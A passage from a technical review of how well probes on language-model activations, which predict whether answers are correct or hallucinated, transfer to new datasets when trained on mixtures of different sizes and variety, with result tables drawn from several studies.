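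The gain was small partly because the related datasets often resembled data already in the mixture. The mixture already included rewritten versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose by only 0.1 points when the short-answer datasets were added. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was on CoPA. All of CoPA's scores are whole or half percentages, which suggests a test set of about 200 examples and a gain of about 13 answers.

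Dilution doesn't seem to explain the difference. Each target had only one or two related datasets, which joined a pool of 41, but logistic regression learned a good deal from the target itself even when it was just one dataset among 49. The choice of heads can't explain the difference either, because the team used the original training tasks to select them in all three settings. The settings differed in how the probe weighted the outputs of those heads.

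Adding related data sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding CNN Daily Mail to the mixture reduced the mean-difference probe's accuracy on XSum from 75.82% to 67.66%, and the fine-tuned model's from 78.66% to 58.20%. Adding XSum, however, raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CNN Daily Mail from 85.68% to 95.82%. Two datasets that share a task can therefore differ in ways that affect a classifier's accuracy.

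Adding the target's own examples also helped some datasets much more than others. More than half of the 7.7-point average gain came from the two summarisation datasets, where logistic regression gained 24.6 points on XSum and 10.5 on CNN Daily Mail. GPT-4 wrote the wrong summaries in these datasets, while the correct ones came with the datasets, so a probe trained on examples of them could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. The other six targets gained 4.4 points on average. The three short-answer recall datasets among them gained only about 3, because training on the 14 other tasks had already brought the probe fairly close to what training on the target could achieve.

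The mean-difference probe hardly benefited from the target's examples. It averaged 70.47% on unseen tasks, 69.50% with related datasets in training and 71.64% with the target included. One dataset among 49 only slightly shifts the averages that set the probe's direction, whereas logistic regression can give weight to a pattern that helps with one dataset, as long as it does little harm on the others. Adding graded answers from the intended domain to a large training pool would therefore improve a mean-difference probe only a little.

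### Accuracy as the number of tasks grew

Liu and colleagues also increased the training mixture in steps, from one task to all 14, and tested each version on the same eight unseen-task targets. They report that average accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks, but they do not identify where it levelled off. Their account does not establish that the first few tasks brought most of the gain, or that the last few brought none.

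The shape of the curve is hard to infer from its endpoints. Going from TruthfulQA alone to the full mixture added 40 datasets and 14.8 points, an average of about 0.4 points per dataset, but the first additions may have contributed much more than that and the last ones much less. The experiment with related datasets provides weak evidence about how much improvement was still possible. Adding one or two related datasets per target to a mixture of 41 improved logistic regression by 2.1 points. That is more per dataset than the earlier average, so well-matched data could still help at that size, but the effect of a fifteenth unrelated task remains unknown.

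Each step along the curve added a new task, new datasets and more examples at the same time. The number of examples probably mattered little, since 10 per dataset worked about as well as 800. The effect of a step also depends on which task it adds, so the curve may rise at a different point if reading comprehension joins the mixture before true-or-false statements than if it joins after them. To keep larger mixtures from selecting more heads, the team limited the number of heads per dataset to 160 divided by the number of datasets. Each dataset could therefore use up to 40 heads in a mixture of four datasets, but only four heads in a mixture of 40.

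Fine-tuning benefited more from added tasks than the probes did. With one training task, the fine-tuned model did worse on unseen tasks than the probes, but with a diverse mixture it did much better. So if a linear probe stops improving at some number of tasks, the limit may be the probe rather than the data.

### Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B

The unseen-task experiment gave higher accuracies on the two other models. The table shows averages over the same eight targets, in percent.

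| Model | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Asking the model | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 69.24 | 70.47 | 64.76 | 60.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.15 | 77.11 | 59.10 | 64.30 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 72.57 | 73.88 | 72.65 | 66.11 |

Liu and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that the boundary between true and false becomes more pronounced in more advanced models. But for Llama 2, the probes' advantage over asking the model shrank with size. The mean-difference probe was 5.7 points more accurate than the 7B model's judgments of the same answers, but only 1.2 points more accurate than the 13B model's, and logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the 13B model's judgments. The larger model was better at judging answers when asked, and the probe improved less. A probe can still take less compute, since it doesn't require a second query.

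Mistral 7B showed the largest benefit, with its mean-difference probe beating the best alternative, the probability of the answer, by 12.8 points. It was also the only base model of the three. A model without chat training may answer questions about its own correctness poorly even when its activations contain that information. Three models, two of them from the same family, are too few to separate the effects of size, training and architecture. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the team left models of around 70 billion to future work.

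### Hundreds of datasets, mostly of two kinds

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a much larger collection of more than 700 datasets, covering 15 types of task. They had Llama 2 7B generate its own answer to each query. They used a probe on the last token of the query to predict, before the model answered, whether the response would be a hallucination, meaning a plausible but unfaithful or nonsensical response.

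The datasets are less varied than their number suggests. Translation has 394 and question answering has 207, while grammar correction and number conversion have two each. Many of the translation datasets differ only in the language pair or the direction of translation. School and university subjects from one multiple-choice exam also count as separate question-answering datasets.

Ji and colleagues graded the responses with three automatic measures: overlap with the reference text, logical consistency with it, and a score based on questions generated from the text. They labeled a response faithful if it passed the consistency test and scored above the median on the other two measures, and a hallucination if it failed all three. Mixed cases, which are probably the hardest to predict, got no label. The probe was a small neural network with about 90 million weights, compared with several thousand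 for the linear probes of Liu and colleagues.

Average accuracy across the 15 task types was 84.32%, ranging from 74.22% on dialogue to 96.00% on number conversion. Accuracy on question answering was 82.55%. By comparison, when Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 beforehand whether it could answer a query accurately, it nearly always answered yes.

Accuracy fell when the datasets were new, and fell further when the task was new too:

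| Training task | Test task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Unseen question-answering datasets | 73.32 |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.10 |
| Translation | Unseen translation datasets | 73.81 |
| Translation | Question answering | 37.50 |

A further test used ANAH, a dataset of question-answering responses with annotated hallucinations. The probe trained on question answering reached 78.83% on its English part, so it transferred well to an outside dataset for the same task. The probe trained on translation was wrong on most of the question-answering examples. These results suggest that training on many datasets from one task family doesn't make a probe work in another. But Ji and colleagues did not vary the number of source datasets and tested transfer between only two tasks, so their results can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' curve.

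In another experiment, they predicted Llama 2's hallucinations from the internal states of a different model, Mistral 7B. Accuracy dropped by less than 4 points on each of the four tasks, and by only 1.6 on question answering. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any similar model that reads the query, so the probe may have mainly learned to recognise difficult questions. The features that make a question difficult probably vary between tasks, which could explain the poor transfer from translation to question answering.

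### Later extensions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a broad training mixture on a larger and newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. Linear probes trained on a single domain scored above 0.95 within it, but some failed badly elsewhere. Probes trained on sycophancy, for instance, did not transfer to the paper's main group of truth datasets. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset, which shows that one direction can work for all of them. But as in the third setting of Liu and colleagues, the mixture included each target's domain, so it is still unknown whether that direction would work on a domain outside the mixture.

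Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, studied transfer using answers that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B generated themselves. They accepted that training on many datasets gives decent transfer but considered it too much work, because it requires collecting data from every task. Instead, they gave the probe extra inputs that mean the same thing in any dataset, such as the probability of the chosen answer and the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible outputs. These inputs improved transfer in most cases and worsened it in some. In the cases they examined, the failures occurred when the probe gave the new inputs too little weight relative to the hidden state. Ha and Vo tested mixtures of two datasets but did not repeat the training on 41.

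## How much do mixtures of two to nine datasets gain?

Few developers would grade answers to 41 datasets for every new model, so it matters how well probes transfer when trained on only a few. Azizian and colleagues describe conflicting early results. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true-or-false statements about several subjects and found that they worked well on another subject. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on two tasks, and the probes failed on a third. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on a diverse mixture of tasks to judge its own reliability. Its performance dropped on a held-out dataset but remained decent. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so this result suggests at most an upper limit on how well a probe on a fixed model could do.

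### Three datasets in place of TruthfulQA

Cho and colleagues report the largest gain from a small mixture. They fed supplied answers to eight models and tested probes on three target datasets: SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (claims to check against known facts). They compared a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone with one trained jointly on three datasets that excluded the target, presumably TruthfulQA and the other two targets.

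Before fitting either probe, the team used partial least squares to reduce each activation vector to five numbers. This method keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most closely with the correctness labels. The AUROCs below are averages over the three targets.

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three datasets | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
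| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

The paper's comparison uses in-domain scores on TruthfulQA, which are the wrong ceiling for three other datasets. The last column here instead averages the paper's scores for probes trained and tested on each target dataset. Those probes kept eight numbers per activation rather than five.

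In the five Llama, Qwen2 and Mistral models, the mixture closed between 43% and 89% of the gap between the TruthfulQA probe and a probe trained on the target. In the three GPT-2 models, it closed at most 24%. Cho and colleagues can't tell whether size or training explains the difference, because every GPT-2 model they tested has fewer than a billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the other five are larger and instruction-tuned. The GPT-2 models may also contain too little knowledge of the answers for a mixture to detect, since even probes trained on SciQ or CommonsenseQA reached only 0.61 to 0.69 on those same datasets.

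The comparison changes which datasets the probe trains on as well as how many. TruthfulQA is an odd choice of single source, because a model may confidently rate as true the misconceptions that the dataset covers. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each supplied answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROC was 0.952 on SciQ, 0.931 on FEVER and 0.925 on CommonsenseQA, but only 0.477 on TruthfulQA. The datasets added to the mixture are therefore more like the targets than TruthfulQA is, because the model judges their answers mostly correctly. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might have transferred to SciQ nearly as well as the mixture did. The paper's transfer tests use no single source other than TruthfulQA, so the mixture can't be compared with the best single dataset.

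Asking the model is also a strong baseline. It averaged 0.936 on the three targets, compared with 0.905 for the probe trained on three datasets, and it needed no graded answers.

The single-source scores are uncertain. An appendix lists the TruthfulQA probe's results on each target for six of the eight models, and their averages differ from those in the main results. For Qwen2 1.5B, the average is 0.647 in the appendix rather than 0.532, which would cut the gain from 0.316 to 0.201. For GPT-2 Medium, it is 0.558, higher than the mixture's 0.538. Mistral 7B has the largest gain, 0.394, but its transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds, so the gain could easily have been much higher or lower.

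The gains were also uneven across targets. On Llama 3.2 3B, the mixture raised AUROC by 0.24 on SciQ and 0.23 on CommonsenseQA. The average gain over the three targets was only 0.15, which implies a slight loss on the third, FEVER. TruthfulQA probes usually transferred best to FEVER, so FEVER had the least room for improvement.

Cho and colleagues excluded a fifth dataset, HaluEval, from these averages because its structure differs so much from TruthfulQA's. Each HaluEval item combines a question, a passage and an answer, and probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on them, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. Excluding HaluEval is reasonable for studying transfer between similar datasets, but a deployed probe will also be used on dissimilar data.

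Reducing the activations to five numbers also helped, without any new data. On Qwen2 7B, a TruthfulQA probe averaged 0.55 on the three targets with all 3,584 entries and 0.68 with five numbers. Both probes in the table used five numbers, so the gain from three datasets is in addition to this one.

### One dataset or nine, with the same number of examples

A mixture usually has more examples than a single dataset, but Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, held the amount of training data constant. They trained over 2,000 probes on answers generated by language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and compared five kinds of training data for each target. The collection has ten datasets, so a leave-one-dataset-out probe could train on up to nine.

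Six of the ten datasets served as targets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation about a passage) require short answers. PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and the summarisation datasets XSum and CNN Daily Mail require long ones. For the short-answer targets, training on a "different task" therefore means training on summarisation.

The labels were not simply right or wrong. A smaller language model called AlignScore rated how far each answer agreed with the reference, and the probes learned to predict that rating. To score a probe, Stacey and colleagues discarded answers one after another, starting with those the probe trusted least, and tracked the average quality of what remained. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area A under that curve with two references:

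PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, 1 means discarding them in a perfect order, and a negative value is worse than random. PRR is on a different scale from AUROC. The table gives the PRR of a small neural network whose input is a middle layer's hidden states, averaged over all the tokens of the answer.

| Training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
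|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All datasets but the target | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, training on the broad mixture beat training on a single dataset from the same task by 0.20 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma. Both training sets had the same number of examples, so the gain came from the examples' sources. This is better evidence for mixing than the comparison by Cho and colleagues, where the amount of data may also have changed.

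Mixing datasets helped less when none of them came from the target's task family. Going from one dataset to several from a different task added 0.03 for Llama and 0.09 for Gemma. The broad mixture, which included other question-answering datasets, beat the mixture without them by 0.11 for Llama but only 0.05 for Gemma.

On short answers, probes trained on a single dataset from a different task transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset from the same task, for both models. This is the opposite of what one would expect. With one source, transfer must depend a good deal on which dataset the experimenter picks. Part of a mixture's advantage over a single dataset may be that it doesn't rely entirely on one poor choice.

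For long answers, probes trained on the broad mixture scored close to zero on both models, below probes trained on the single dataset from the same task.

The method in the last row of the table needs no training. It uses the probability that the model gave to its whole answer, and on short answers it beat the hidden-state probe in every transfer setting. Only one of the eleven trained or hybrid methods that Stacey and colleagues compared beat it on unseen short-answer datasets, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 on Llama with the broad mixture. That method also uses the answer's probability as one of its components.

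### How far a mixture falls short of the target's own data

When Azizian and colleagues held out each of their seven datasets in turn, the probe trained on the other six always did substantially worse than one trained on the held-out dataset. This was true even when the mixture included a similar dataset, as it did for GSM8K and TriviaQA. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. A linear probe could therefore handle all seven datasets at once, if it was trained on graded answers from each.

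They then tried a more flexible probe with 16 "experts", each a two-layer neural network, and a gate that selects experts based on the hidden state. The experts are meant to specialise, so that no single direction has to work for every kind of question. For each target, the team trained this probe on the other six datasets and searched over the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and an extra term that controls the gate. Even with the settings that worked best on the target, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

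Azizian and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer poorly because the tasks differ inside the model, not because the probes are too simple. Their result is also compatible with a weaker claim, that six datasets are too few for a flexible classifier to learn anything more general. A gate trained on only six kinds of question, for example, may have no useful way to route a seventh. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned model likewise needed a diverse mixture before it outperformed their probes.

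With three datasets, Cho and colleagues came much closer to the in-domain score than Azizian and colleagues did with six. Cho and colleagues' tasks were easier in at least two ways. Every target consisted of factual claims or questions, with no arithmetic, and TruthfulQA's paired answers controlled for difficulty. They also reduced the activations to five numbers, while Azizian and colleagues' linear probe used all 3,584.

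The layer and token may also matter. Azizian and colleagues read one token at the end of the answer, either at the last layer or three-quarters of the way through the model. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over the answer's tokens transferred better than using a single token, and that middle layers transferred better than the last. On Llama's short answers, moving from the middle layer to the last lowered the in-domain PRR from 0.63 to 0.54 and the broad mixture's PRR more, from 0.46 to 0.26. With several datasets from a different task, PRR fell from 0.35 to −0.14, below the 0.18 that the last layer achieved with one such dataset. On Gemma, however, the layer made almost no difference to the broad mixture (0.35 and 0.34).

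Some probes that perform equally well in-domain differ greatly on a new target. Like the hidden-state probe, a small transformer that reads attention features scored 0.63 on Llama's short answers when trained on the target, but it scored 0.17 when trained on the broad mixture. In-domain scores could not have identified the hidden-state probe as the one that transferred.

The apparent loss also depends on the grader. Stacey and colleagues took the middle-layer probe for Llama, which had learned from AlignScore ratings, and rescored its results with three other graders. ROUGE-L measures the overlap in wording with the reference answer, exact match requires the same wording, and the last grader is a language model acting as judge. On short answers, the PRRs were:

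| Grader | Target itself | All but the target | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Language model judge | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The broad mixture kept 81% of the in-domain score when graded by the language model judge, and about 70% under the two measures of wording. For several datasets from a different task, the figure ranged from 47% to 71%. On long answers, grading with the judge raised the broad mixture's score from 0.03 to 0.14, still under half of the in-domain score. Transfer on long answers improved substantially when a judge also labeled the training answers. A poor grader can make a probe look less transferable than it is, perhaps because the grader's errors differ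 between datasets and the probe learns to predict them.

This can't account for Azizian and colleagues' pessimistic result, since they already used a language model to grade the answers.

### Probabilities and cut-offs on new datasets

A cut-off that suits the training mixture may not suit the target, so Azizian and colleagues tested whether a more cautious one could make up for poor transfer. They aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in the held-out dataset. They started with the plain cut-off of a probe trained on the other six, then tried conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off using a separate batch of graded answers. The standard form places the cut-off so that no more than 30% of the wrong answers in that batch would pass. The 30% limit is guaranteed for new questions of the same kind as the batch, but here the batch came from the source datasets. A third method, designed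 for several tasks, is meant to allow for differences between them.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. The version for several tasks accepted less than 30% of them in at least 80% of the tests, but it also rejected three-quarters of the correct answers.

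If a model gave 100 answers to questions from a new domain, half of them correct, the plain cut-off would, at these average rates, accept 26 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, so about 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The most cautious method would accept 12 correct answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones, about 27% wrong. The user would have far fewer answers, and they would be only moderately more reliable, because changing the cut-off cannot correct the probe's poor ranking of the answers.

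*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixture of just two datasets, TriviaQA and GSM8K. Its probe differs somewhat from an ordinary correctness probe in that it reads only the question, averages the last token's activations over all layers, and outputs the probability that the model would answer correctly. The team measured that probability by sampling 100 answers to each question.

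They scored the probes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and measured rates at which the model solves a question, so lower is better. If the model solves a question 80% of the time and the probe predicts 60%, that question contributes 0.04. None of the five target datasets below was in the mixture. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, so it is in the same task family as TriviaQA, while MATH and AIME are in the same family as GSM8K. MMLU and GPQA are exams that cover many subjects (GPQA is the harder one), and the mixture had no datasets from their task family.

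| Model | Training data | SimpleQA | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| | Both | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| | Target itself | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| | GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
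| | Both | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| | Target itself | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| | GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| | Both | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.126 |
| | Target itself | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.146 |

Yang and colleagues observe that the mixture often gave the best or second-best score on the related datasets, but with only three probes to rank, second best is easy to achieve. The mixture beat the better of the two single-source probes in 8 of the 15 cases. It won on AIME for all three models, although that test has only 90 questions. It never beat GSM8K alone on MATH, and for two models it did worse there than either single source. On the two exams, it helped gpt-oss-20b, hurt Qwen3 8B and gave a mixed result for Olmo.

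A developer wouldn't know in advance which single source was better, so averages over the five targets may be a fairer basis for comparison. On average, the mixture did better than TriviaQA alone for Olmo (0.090 against 0.114) and gpt-oss-20b (0.090 against 0.105), but worse for Qwen3 8B (0.121 against 0.111). GSM8K alone was far worse, at 0.20 to 0.28.

That last result arose because the GSM8K probe had apparently learned little except that gpt-oss-20b is nearly always right. The model solves 96% of GSM8K but only 4% of SimpleQA. A probe that predicted 96% for every question would have a Brier score of at least 0.85 on SimpleQA, and the GSM8K probe scored 0.863. Adding TriviaQA, where the model is right about 65% of the time, corrects this overestimate. Some of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from a wider range of success rates, which could improve a probe's Brier score without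 improving how it ranks questions.

The choice of training dataset could matter more than using two. On MATH, a probe trained on MMLU alone beat one trained on the mixture of TriviaQA and GSM8K in all three models, scoring 0.053, 0.070 and 0.022. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and its probe used only 1,531 questions, while the mixture included 7,473 from each dataset.

Training on the target dataset was not always best. On GPQA, which had 348 training questions, the probe trained on the mixture beat the one trained on GPQA for gpt-oss-20b, and a probe trained on TriviaQA alone did so for Qwen3 8B. When only a few hundred graded questions are available in the target domain, a large dataset from another domain may work just as well.

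### The results side by side

These comparisons test a single dataset against a mixture of fixed size rather than adding datasets one at a time, so they don't show where the gain flattens between two and nine datasets. Comparing across papers doesn't show this either, because the targets, graders and measures differ. In their survey of earlier work, Stacey and colleagues found no two papers that tested transfer on the same combination of datasets, and 46% of the papers left out a strong baseline that needs no labels.

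Each row below is therefore best read from left to right. Higher is better for AUROC and PRR, and lower is better for the Brier score. Cho and colleagues use TruthfulQA as the single source, and Yang and colleagues use TriviaQA.

| Study and model | Measure | Number of sources | Single source, held-out target | Mixture, held-out target | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Olmo 3 7B | Brier | 2 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
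| Yang, Qwen3 8B | Brier | 2 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.078 |
| Yang, gpt-oss-20b | Brier | 2 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| Cho, GPT-2 | AUROC | 3 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| Cho, Qwen2 7B | AUROC | 3 | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Cho, Mistral 7B | AUROC | 3 | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |
| Azizian, Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC | 6 | Good only between similar datasets | Substantially below the target's own probe | Highest |
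| Stacey, Llama 3.1 8B, short answers, different task | PRR | Several | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Stacey, Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | PRR | Up to 9 | 0.26 (same task) | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Stacey, Gemma 2 9B, short answers | PRR | Up to 9 | 0.11 (same task) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Stacey, Llama 3.1 8B, long answers | PRR | Up to 9 | 0.07 (same task) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

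## Which matters more: the number of datasets, their variety or the number of examples?

Adding a dataset to a training mixture usually increases the number of sources, the range of topics and question formats, and the number of graded answers all at once. If the probe then transfers better, any of the three could be the reason. Preparing a new source also takes more work than adding answers from one already in use.

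The number of datasets matters little by itself. Splitting TriviaQA into ten files and calling them ten datasets would not change the probe. Ji and colleagues' 700-odd datasets were also less varied than one might expect from so many.

To find out which change helps, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other two steady. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| What changes | First training set | Second training set |
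|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 800 from one trivia dataset | 8,000 from the same dataset |
| Sources only | 800 from one trivia dataset | 80 from each of ten similar trivia datasets |
| Variety only | 80 from each of ten similar trivia datasets | 80 from each of ten datasets with different tasks |
| All three | 800 from one trivia dataset | 800 from each of ten datasets with different tasks |

Most experiments with mixtures resemble the last row. Several teams have also run the comparison in the first row, and all found that a linear probe stops improving after surprisingly few examples.

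### How many examples are enough?

Liu and colleagues trained on up to 800 examples from each dataset and saw no significant gain from using more. When they kept all the training tasks but used only 10 examples from each dataset, average accuracy on unseen task families was about as good as with 800. Across 41 datasets, this cut the training set from as many as 32,800 examples to 410.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues varied the number of examples from a single source, TriviaQA. They trained mean-difference probes on random samples of different sizes, ten times per size, and averaged the AUROCs. The probes already worked well with 160 examples, and with 2,560 they matched probes trained on all 48,540. Probes for larger models needed fewer examples.

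Cho and colleagues reported the smallest number, from tests on new questions in TruthfulQA. Their classifier first reduces each activation to a few numbers, as in their transfer experiments. It then compares the distances from the result, x, to the average of the correct answers (μ_c) and the average of the incorrect ones (μ_i):

score(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖))

Suppose again that the averages are (4, 1) for correct answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. An activation of (4, 2) is 1 away from the first and 3 away from the second, so it scores 0.88. The score is 0.5 where an activation is equally far from both averages, so the boundary is the same as that of a mean-difference probe on the reduced activations.

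On GPT-2, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues describe the result at 25 labels as 90% of the full-data score, which implies a full-data score of about 0.77. Random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so 25 labels achieved about 70% of the full-data improvement over chance, and 100 achieved nearly all of it.

The three experiments measured different things:

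| | Liu and colleagues | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 41 datasets pooled | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
| Test | Unseen task families | New TriviaQA questions and five other datasets | New TruthfulQA questions |
| Answers | Supplied | The model's own | Supplied, in right and wrong pairs |
| Probe | Logistic regression and mean-difference, on selected attention heads | Mean-difference, on the residual stream | Distance to two averages, on reduced activations |
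| Examples needed | 10 per dataset, 410 in total | 160 for good results, 2,560 to match the full dataset | 25 for 90% of the full-data AUROC |

The standards for "enough" also differ. Matching the score from the full dataset is much harder than reaching 90% of it, and this difference alone could explain much of the gap between 25 and 2,560.

Pairing also reduces the number of labels needed, because differences in topic and difficulty largely cancel out. With a model's own answers they don't, and the two classes are rarely the same size. Suppose a model gets 90% of 160 questions right, leaving 144 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. If both classes are equally spread out, the sampling variance of the difference between their averages is proportional to

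1/144 + 1/16 ≈ 0.069

A balanced set would reach the same precision with about 58 examples. The shortage of wrong answers therefore wastes nearly two-thirds of the grading.

The type of probe matters less at these sizes. On Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues compared their classifier, which uses distance to the averages, with logistic regression at six budgets from 10 to 400 labels. The two scored within half a percentage point of each other up to 100 labels. With 200 or more, their classifier scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher, reaching 0.907 against 0.894 at 400.

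All these numbers exclude some of the graded answers used to build a working probe. Liu and colleagues also used 4,100 validation examples to choose their attention heads, and tuned other settings on further examples from the same datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer. A few hundred examples may be enough to find the probe direction once a developer knows which layer or attention heads to use, but a developer starting with a new model doesn't know that yet.

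### What more examples can't fix

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Going from 160 TriviaQA examples to 2,560 cuts that error to a quarter, and going from 2,560 to 48,540 cuts the remaining error to less than a quarter. Since the second increase brought almost no improvement, sampling error can't be limiting the probe's performance on other datasets.

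The clearest example is GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems. Probes trained on TriviaQA stayed close to chance on it at every sample size, even with nineteen times as many trivia questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got clearly better results by training on GSM8K itself.

Performance on simple sums took more trivia training examples to level off than performance on any other target. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors are so varied that it takes many examples to average them out. This explanation is odd because the training examples were all trivia questions. Perhaps only a small part of the direction learned from trivia is useful for sums, so sampling error obscures it more easily.

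The experiment by Liu and colleagues also allows a rough comparison between variety and volume. Their TruthfulQA probes had up to 800 training examples, and the pooled probes seem to have outperformed them with 410. But TruthfulQA is a weak baseline, and the pooled probes also benefited from heads chosen with validation data from all 41 datasets.

### One broad dataset or several narrow ones

A single dataset can supply variety. The range of topics in TriviaQA may explain why probes trained on it transferred best in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Its size is unlikely to be the reason, even though it had about 60,000 questions and the other five sources had 6,000 to 16,000 each. A probe trained on 2,560 TriviaQA questions did about as well as one trained on all of them, and every other dataset supplied more than 2,560 questions for training. The choice of layer is harder to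 rule out, because the team had picked the layer that worked best on TriviaQA.

A study of models that take images as well as text found a similar advantage for a broad source. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, trained probes to detect when such a model had misread text in a picture or video. They used four datasets:

- OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions of many kinds, including recognising words, locating text, reading documents and reasoning about what the text means.
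- SEED-Bench-2-Plus has 2,300 questions about charts, maps and web pages.
- HierText has 11,000 images of scenes and documents, for which the team generated questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- EgoTextVQA has questions about videos filmed from a driver's or a household robot's point of view.

The models answered the questions themselves. For each layer, the team averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens and trained a small neural network on the result. The networks for the five best layers then voted on whether to accept the answer. The score, abstention accuracy, is the share of decisions in which the probe accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one. Partly correct answers earned partial credit. The table compares the sources on each target.

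| Model | Target | OCRBench v2 | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | HierText | EgoTextVQA | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.654 | – | 0.568 | 0.658 | 0.763 |
| | HierText | 0.669 | 0.563 | – | 0.625 | 0.709 |
| | EgoTextVQA | 0.680 | 0.547 | 0.645 | – | 0.738 |
| Gemma3-12B | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.697 | – | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.748 |
| | HierText | 0.697 | 0.508 | – | 0.551 | 0.715 |
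| | EgoTextVQA | 0.622 | 0.629 | 0.542 | – | 0.647 |

OCRBench v2, the broadest source, was the best of the three available sources in four of the six rows and came within 0.01 of the best in the other two. No other source was as reliable. For example, the probe trained on EgoTextVQA did well on SEED-Bench-2-Plus with Qwen but poorly with Gemma.

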